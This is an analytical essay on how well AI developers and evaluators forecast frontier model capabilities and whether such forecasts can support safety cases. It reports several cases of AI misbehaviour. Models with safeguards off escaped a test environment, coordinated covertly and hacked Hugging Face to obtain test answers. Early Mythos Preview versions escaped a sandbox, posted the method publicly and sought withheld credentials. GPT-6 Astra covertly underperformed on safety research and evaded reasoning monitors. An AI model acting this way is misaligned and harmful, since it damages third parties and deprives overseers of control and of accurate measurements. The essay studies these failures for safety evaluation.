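OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The forecast caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on August 28.

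OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after it had the model, so it had to strengthen its protections while holding back parts of the work. Anthropic had mostly avoided this problem in 2025, when it had about three months' warning. It used some of that time to pay outsiders to attack its new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it released Opus 4.

### Why the hits prove little

| Developer and date | What it expected | What followed | Lead time |
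|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 | Applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution | 3 months |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Upcoming models will reach High in biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High | 1 month |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Models will reach High in cybersecurity in the near future | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Under 3 months |
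| OpenAI, December 2025 | Each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.2-Codex did not; treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical in Astra | Concluded that Astra was Critical | 25 days |

None of these notices gave a percentage, a deadline or a test score that would show whether the forecast was right. Without a deadline, a forecast that "upcoming models" will reach some level can't be proved wrong, because a later model might still reach it. Anyone who expected models to keep improving could have made the same forecast. By contrast, the pass rates that OpenAI registered for GPT-4 in 2023 could have turned out plainly wrong.

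One can try to score Anthropic's remark anyway. "Substantial probability" might mean anything from 30% to 80%, and nobody knows whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. These are the possible Brier scores (lower is better):

| Meaning of "substantial probability" | If Opus 4 needed ASL-3 | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Anthropic has published nothing that would let a reader tell whether the statement was a good forecast or a bad one.

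The company that made the forecast also decided the outcome. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, assesses the risks and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts contribute evidence, but OpenAI makes the decision. A developer that has publicly warned about its next model has already prepared the safeguards and explained why they matter, so applying them is the easy choice, even if the company doesn't care whether its forecast looks right.

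Both companies also act on a lower standard than the one in their definitions. OpenAI defines High capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice, but it applies the safeguards once it can't show that a model falls short of that. This policy is sensible for avoiding harm, but it means that a warning can come true without any new ability, because saturated tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

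Developers could easily write a notice that outsiders could score. An invented example is "a 70% chance that the first model we release after July 1 will succeed on at least half of these 40 attacks, as measured by an outside evaluator." The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to make forecasts, and these would also be more useful if the developers published them.

The table also contains only warnings, all from two companies. If a model crossed a threshold without any warning, it wouldn't be there.

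### Sixteen people and Claude Opus 4.6

Developers also say that a model can't yet do something dangerous. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low," because it believed Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of the company's AI research.

Anthropic's tests were no longer much help in showing whether Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tests. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff for ruling this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said that the model couldn't manage ambiguous,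 week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that five of the 16 people surveyed had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one hadn't said. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it received only summaries of them.

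The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%, which is far from "very low." METR also objected to the framing, since the survey's main table was labelled as being about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." It doubted that staff could judge this well, because programmers in a trial it had run believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

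The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report (METR, 2026). Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without reports of the model automating any key field of research. So the staff's three-month forecast seems to have been right, but a forecast of "less than 50%" is easy to get right. METR added that full automation is the wrong place to draw the line, because progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

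### What the February report assumed about later models

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed the assumptions behind its argument about sabotage by models and the events that would put them in doubt, but it didn't predict its next model's abilities. One assumption was that "progress is gradual," with no single release bringing a dramatic improvement. The events included a model whose reasoning improved by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, and one trained with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as its predecessor. Anthropic also warned that its experience with past models couldn't show that all future ones would be safe.

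This format is better than a vague warning because each condition is either met or not, although only Anthropic can check some of them. The assumption about gradual progress held for about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's own index. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the jump from Opus 4.6 was worth several normal releases.

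In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also described an unreleased system, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

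The measures that still work give different estimates of how much Model 2 improved on Mythos 5. By thezvi's account, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't train it for a wide range of skills. A forecaster using only the index would have expected almost no change in the ability the risk report was about.

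## Capabilities that surprised the people who built or tested the model

Developers and testers sometimes publish accounts of abilities they had not expected a model to have. Few of these accounts include a forecast written down beforehand, so the forecast error usually cannot be calculated. They do show that expectations were wrong, and roughly by how much if someone ran the same test on the previous model.

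Examples of surprising capabilities can't show how often predictions miss. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had written down a 90% range for each, about 21 scores would still have fallen outside their ranges, about half of them above. Someone could write a startling report about those ten or so high scores, while the roughly 191 scores within their ranges would go unreported.

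### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be strong. According to the model's system card, early signs in training pointed to very high general ability. For the first time, the company ran a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a new model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic had published nothing beforehand to suggest that Claude Mythos Preview would be exceptionally good at hacking. In March its staff wrote that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In internal tests, Opus 4.6 had almost never written an exploit without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model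 was "in a different league."

The March remark was true of Opus 4.6 and was not a forecast about its successor. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview by then, so they may already have known that the remark would not hold for the next model. But an outsider who used it to predict what the next model could do would have been badly wrong within weeks.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Those results come from the early version, and the table combines them with Anthropic's.

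| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated network attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network attack: complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Open-source programs: crashes of the two mildest kinds | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs: full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
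| Firefox: working exploits for known flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The jump looks modest on rows that give partial credit or test an easier skill, and much larger on rows that count only complete successes. All-or-nothing scoring can make a steady gain look like a leap, as with exact-match test scores. Someone who had followed the average number of steps completed in the simulated attack would have been much less surprised than someone who had counted takeovers.

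The most quoted result is Mythos Preview's 181 successful exploits of Firefox, but nearly all of them relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic's system card describes the test as 250 trials, which would make the success rate 72%. The models attacked the browser's JavaScript engine without the outer layers of protection that a real browser has. Mythos Preview was still clearly better than the older models. It beat them even after Anthropic removed the two flaws, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably.

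Carlini and colleagues wrote of the model's hacking abilities, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, a forecaster who asked Anthropic what it was training the model to do would not have learned about hacking. The ability may still have been foreseeable, because writing an exploit is a kind of programming, and Anthropic was certainly trying to improve the model's programming.

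AI models were already improving quickly at hacking when Mythos Preview was tested, according to the AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network used for the attack had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

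Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that oversights it found late in its evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all. The card describes two faults that could have this effect. Software for some of the research tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those able to handle a million, and the grader for Cybench had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Anthropic corrected both and reports that the first made no difference to its earlier conclusions. Underestimating an older model in this way makes the next model's improvement look larger, and so more surprising, than it is.

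### The sceptics' case

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one further flaw, of low severity, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

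In June, Epoch AI assessed these claims by treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It agreed with Anthropic about exploiting them. On its combined measure, the April version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 had seemed just as good partly because some testers had used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

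Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may overstate the model's advantage, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to partners who used the model to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already pointed out is much easier than finding it. The curl result is better evidence for the sceptics, though it covers only one program. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

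The seven-month figure is also an imperfect measure of surprise, because nobody could have made the forecast it implies before the model was announced. Epoch AI drew the trend line two months after the announcement, and much of the model's lead came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after the first comparisons with GPT-5.5. A forecaster in March had mostly older tests to work with, such as Cybench, where Mythos Preview scored 100%.

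### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on 898 real software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the most they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet. They got around this by exploiting previously unknown flaws, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

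Hugging Face reported an intrusion on July 16, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own tests. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The incident contributed to the pause in training described in the previous section. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman calling it "a significant security incident."

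The break-in didn't raise the models' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how they had solved the problem, although OpenAI's version did not.

### Whether OpenAI should have expected it

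Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the hacking ability itself was no surprise. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the institute's simulated corporate network. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had reported that the same model found several unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict. Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the evidence that pointed the right way, but that evidence existed before the event.

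OpenAI's safety policy supports Epoch AI's argument. Since February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. A company that assumes this about a model should also assume that the model might find unknown flaws in the company's test environment.

OpenAI relied on the environment to contain the models. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and concluded that the incident showed that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings." That wording suggests that the company had not fully expected the capabilities it saw in tests to carry over to real-world settings. In August it said that it had "tested and validated" the isolation, and that the models got out by combining several unknown flaws.

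Some evidence supported OpenAI's position. In the spring, outside testers had put an early version of Mythos Preview in a properly configured, up-to-date test environment, and it found no new way out. But they called their results a lower bound, because the model was still improving with more computing time when they stopped. The agents that drove the July incident used a very large amount of reasoning. Although they were meant to work separately, they had also found a way to leave one another messages, so each could build on what the others had discovered. A test of one model with a modest budget is therefore weak evidence of what many copies can do together.

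This case also shows a problem with waiting for an evaluation to find out how dangerous a model is, because running this one safely required knowing that already. OpenAI had predicted, without writing it down, that the models could not escape from the environment, and the harm occurred when they escaped during the evaluation.

OpenAI also had warnings about the models' behaviour. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. They fixed that problem and the tests resumed. OpenAI has said it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That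 estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Outsiders had seen similar behaviour on a smaller scale. On June 26, about two weeks before the break-in, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR cautioned that a test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos Preview sometimes got past network restrictions during training to download data that let it skip the work. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

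Taken together, these reports could have led someone to predict that a strong model would cheat on a hard test, and perhaps that it would try to leave the test environment to do so. It is harder to argue that anyone should have predicted a days-long attack on another company. One of the investigators OpenAI brought in from METR and Redwood Research called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour and motivations, while Epoch AI wrote about the models' capabilities.

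### Three kinds of surprise

The cases involve three different failures, and a better forecast of test scores would prevent only one of them.

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publicly predicted the ability | Mythos Preview's exploit writing | The model would be strong in general |
| People had good reason to expect the ability, but their precautions didn't match | OpenAI's test environment | Similar models could take over simulated networks and find unknown flaws |
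| People knew of the ability, but not that the model would use it without being asked | Reckless acts by early versions of Mythos Preview | A 24-hour review had found no reason to hold the model back |

The last row covers what Anthropic's staff saw after they began using Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords and access keys that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent."

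In the review, teams ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel to catch such behaviour, including one that replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. But the worst acts were rare and tended to happen in long sessions, which Anthropic's automated tests do not imitate well. If a model does something reckless once in 10,000 sessions, a review of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 sessions of ordinary use will include about ten cases. Anthropic said that it would repeat the review for future models and run more tests inside the tools that staff use.

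A model's inclinations are also harder to measure than its abilities because they depend so much on the setting. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A developer who had tested the model only under those conditions would have thought the risk in July was tiny.

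A model's inclinations can also affect its capability scores. METR's time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Forecasting that number would have required predicting both the cheating and how METR would count it.

The Hugging Face incident fits more than one row. OpenAI failed to prepare for an ability that its own policy assumed, and it underestimated how far the models would go to get an answer. I would put more weight on the failure to prepare, since precautions would have mattered whichever models turned out to be inclined to cheat.

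 Better isolation and monitoring would have limited the damage even if OpenAI had misjudged the inclination completely.

### Leaps that did not arrive

Reports of the opposite error, expecting a leap that didn't come, are much harder to find. The best example also comes from Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

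Anthropic noted that it followed up only on positive claims, which biases the comparison. This check would have missed any important contribution that nobody noticed. These were also early impressions of a model that people were already using, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting than predictions made in advance.

Of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time. Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power to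 test ideas.

Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall, but it did worse than both on one safety test, which measured how well a model could evade the checks meant to catch dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. A forecaster who had extended the general trend to this test would have overestimated the model. Anthropic reported the result in the biology chapter of a system card more than 240 pages long, but gave the hacking results their own long technical post.

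## Whether such predictions can serve as evidence in a safety case

Assessors already use predictions to argue that a model is safe. In 2025 Anthropic judged that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied that judgement to future models within a set scope, before anyone could test them. METR's own assessment of GPT-5 that summer also covered "near-future models", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

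Predictions can also substitute for an inconclusive test. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. It based this judgment partly on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

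Written out for a safety case, the argument goes like this:

1. Assessors expect the model to lack ability X.
2. Their past expectations of this kind were accurate.
3. So the model probably lacks X.

### Predictions of the same kind

The best public record of accurate predictions is for benchmark scores, but a safety case usually needs a claim about a capability threshold. As of April 2026, a model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. No benchmark score corresponds to this threshold. The 2025 survey had only three settled questions about thresholds, and respondents did slightly worse on them than if they had answered 50% each time.

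A prediction that a model lacks an ability is also hard to confirm. One success disproves it, but failures may only show that the testers used poor tools or gave up early. METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research partly because months had passed without public reports of it doing so. A lack of such reports would be weaker evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, because only selected partners could use it.

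A long run of correct predictions can be weak evidence if the early ones were easy. Suppose assessors judged ten models unable to do X and were right each time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs, the chance that the next prediction is wrong is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The formula treats all ten models as equally informative. But if the first eight were far below the threshold, anybody would have been right about them, and only the last two predictions are evidence of the assessors' skill.

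### How long the record must be

Recording the size of each error gives more information than recording only whether the call was right. Take a record of $n$ forecasts and write each error as the result minus the forecast, so that a positive number is an underestimate. Suppose the next error comes from the same mixture as the old ones, so that their order carries no information. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Each of the $n+1$ errors is then equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that the next one exceeds all the earlier ones is

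$$P = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as there are no ties.

| Settled predictions | Chance that the next underestimate is the worst yet |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The 2025 survey had four benchmarks scored in percentages, and its worst underestimate was 20 points, on the hacking test Cybench. A developer that relied on this record and left a 20-point margin below a threshold could claim only that the chance of the score exceeding the threshold was at most 20%. To lower that figure to 1%, it would need 99 predictions with known results and a margin as wide as the worst underestimate among them. With one forecast per model and six models a year, that would take more than 16 years. Even then, a 1% chance for each model adds up to about a 6% chance each year that at least one model exceeds its threshold.

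The 20% estimate is too low. The same people made all four forecasts in the same year, so their errors were probably correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the survey would count as a single prediction, and the chance of a worse miss next time would be 50%. The true figure for this record is between 20% and 50%.

The formula also gives an average over all the records a developer might have ended up with. If the developer's past predictions happened to be unusually accurate, the margin will be too narrow. With 99 predictions, there is about a 5% chance that misses exceed the margin more than 3% of the time. To be 95% sure that they exceed it less than 1% of the time, a developer would need 299 predictions.

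The safety margin also depends on the scale used to measure forecast errors. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 45% on a hacking test whose threshold is 70%. The 25-point gap is wider than the worst past miss, which was 20 points on Cybench (a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%), so the model seems safe. Measured in odds, though, the Cybench miss was a factor of 2.8, and an error of that size would raise a 45% forecast to just under 70%, leaving almost no margin. The statistics don't show which scale makes old errors comparable with new ones, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer percentage points because they make the model look safer.

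### When training methods change

All of these numbers assume exchangeability, which fails when developers change how they train models. A forecaster who extended the old pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index for a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024 would have been eight points too low. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the predicted time horizon would have been three times too short. The forecaster's earlier errors would have given little warning of a miss that size.

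In a more recent case, Anthropic interviewed the people who built Mythos Preview and traced the model's unusual gains to specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from AI. Anthropic withheld the details because they are sensitive. A trend line drawn from past models includes the average effect of the research advances behind them, but it can't be used to predict an unusually large advance.

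The pace of development can also change. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-month forecast now covers roughly as much progress as a twelve-month forecast did then, so the errors in last year's six-month forecasts probably understate the errors to expect now.

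Errors also come in runs, as the surveys and tournaments showed. When one underestimate makes the next more likely, the order of the errors does carry information, and the formula gives too low a probability even if the training recipe stays the same.

A developer can check for some of this. Anthropic refitted its internal capability index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time. If every new model had appeared to break from the trend at release, the method would have been at fault. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, with large error bars, and said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

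One remedy is to discard the old record whenever training methods change substantially, for instance when a model gets several times more reinforcement learning than its predecessor. A developer that does this restarts at $n = 0$, with no statistical assurance at all, and may have released only three or four models by the time its methods change again. The alternative is to keep a long record that mostly describes models unlike the next one. I don't see a way around this trade-off while developers change their methods every year or so.

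### Why judgement carries more weight now

These predictions matter because developers increasingly can't measure a finished model's capabilities by testing it. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years but "are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

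Anthropic used to report its tests for automated research as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them probably lacked skills needed for faster research. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a language model. A fourfold speedup counts as four to eight hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times. The only 40-hour threshold it missed in the suite was for writing a compiler, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Anthropic wrote that the suite no longer provided evidence that models were below the thresholds that mattered.

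It fell back on two other sources and acknowledged the weaknesses of both. It called trends in performance "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff who use the model "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". The trend is also limited because a steep rise up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, while the threshold concerns the help Mythos Preview will give its successors, which nobody had yet seen.

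In the end Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, which suggested that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these decisions, based this judgement on conversations with employees and on watching research being done. Anthropic called it an informed judgement whose basis is hard to show to outsiders, and was less confident in it than in its conclusion for any earlier model. The judgement may well have been right, but it is not much use in a safety case, because outsiders can't inspect it and a safety case is meant to let other people check the reasoning.

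The problem got worse over the year. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August, but with less confidence, because the best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR staff reported the same difficulty with their own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly while becoming harder to measure.

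### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

METR's two reviews of the August report consider how far limited ability can support a safety argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

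This fairly light review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. I would still take the conclusion seriously, partly because it is awkward for everybody. If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, the argument weakens with every release. Assessors can support it with measurements of an existing model, even if those are poor, but they have only a prediction for the next one. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its own argument.

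METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5, with much better access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research. The two judgements need not conflict, because the July models were newer and Anthropic had revised the threshold in August. Still, a developer that relied on the April judgement three months later could have missed a crossing.

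Outsiders can't settle the question. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated reason, which is fair, was that the information could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it might not have produced agreement. Either way, a record of predictions about thresholds is least likely to include its most useful cases in a form that anyone can score.

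### Models that do worse than they can

This section has so far assumed that past test results are accurate. A model that underperforms without anyone noticing makes those results unreliable too, because forecasters then compare their predictions with scores that are too low.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 4, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. If a forecaster had predicted 12% and seen only the safety version, the record would show a forecast two points too high, although it was four points below what the model could do. More predictions of this kind would lengthen the record without making it more accurate, and would bias the safety margin toward underestimating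 the model's capabilities.

This example doesn't show that Astra's hacking or biology scores are also too low, because it involved research tasks rather than tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap. A developer that had checked Sol and relied on the result for Astra would have repeated the mistake of treating models as exchangeable, this time in whether they try their best on the tasks they are given.

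In 2025 METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which was a reasonable way to look for underperformance. The review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model added to METR's confidence. Such a review depends on legible reasoning, and Astra's is less legible. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly when researchers had told them to try. In such tests Astra sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

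Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reports that Astra mentioned the possibility of being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what its tests could show. If a model recognises a test, the results may reflect its best behaviour or its guess at what the tester wants to see.

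### The case for and against predicted inability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the simplest to argue while models are weak. The safety case template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument based on measured results on tasks that stand in for real attacks. Replacing those measured results with predicted scores would make the argument much weaker.

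The best argument for using predictions as evidence is that safety cases can't avoid them entirely. People find better ways to use a model after its release, and testers rarely have as much time or money as a determined attacker. Anyone who cites a test to argue that a released model is safe is predicting that these differences won't matter. Developers may as well write that prediction down and score its accuracy later.

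One can also defend prediction as one layer among several, because the other layers fail too. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a predicted inability has a 20% chance of being wrong and the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing. Both would fail only 2% of the time if the failures were independent, but they probably aren't. A model that turns out stronger than expected is also better at getting past safeguards, and OpenAI's models got past theirs when they broke out of their test environment in July. If a stronger model had a 50% chance of defeating the safeguards, both would fail 10% of the time.

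Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, accept that tests before release are necessary, but would shift the emphasis from what happens before release to releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents and periodically renewing permission to operate. They point out that Anthropic's 24-hour review did not reveal Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. Anthropic had also found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

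This is persuasive for models that developers can withdraw. It doesn't help with harm before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so developers still have to forecast how far they can trust a model they haven't yet seen at work.

### What the rules ask for

Current rules require some forecasting, but mostly for planning. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had staff make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and better prompting would raise a model's test results before the next full round of testing. The third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publicly discuss how the new model changes the analysis.

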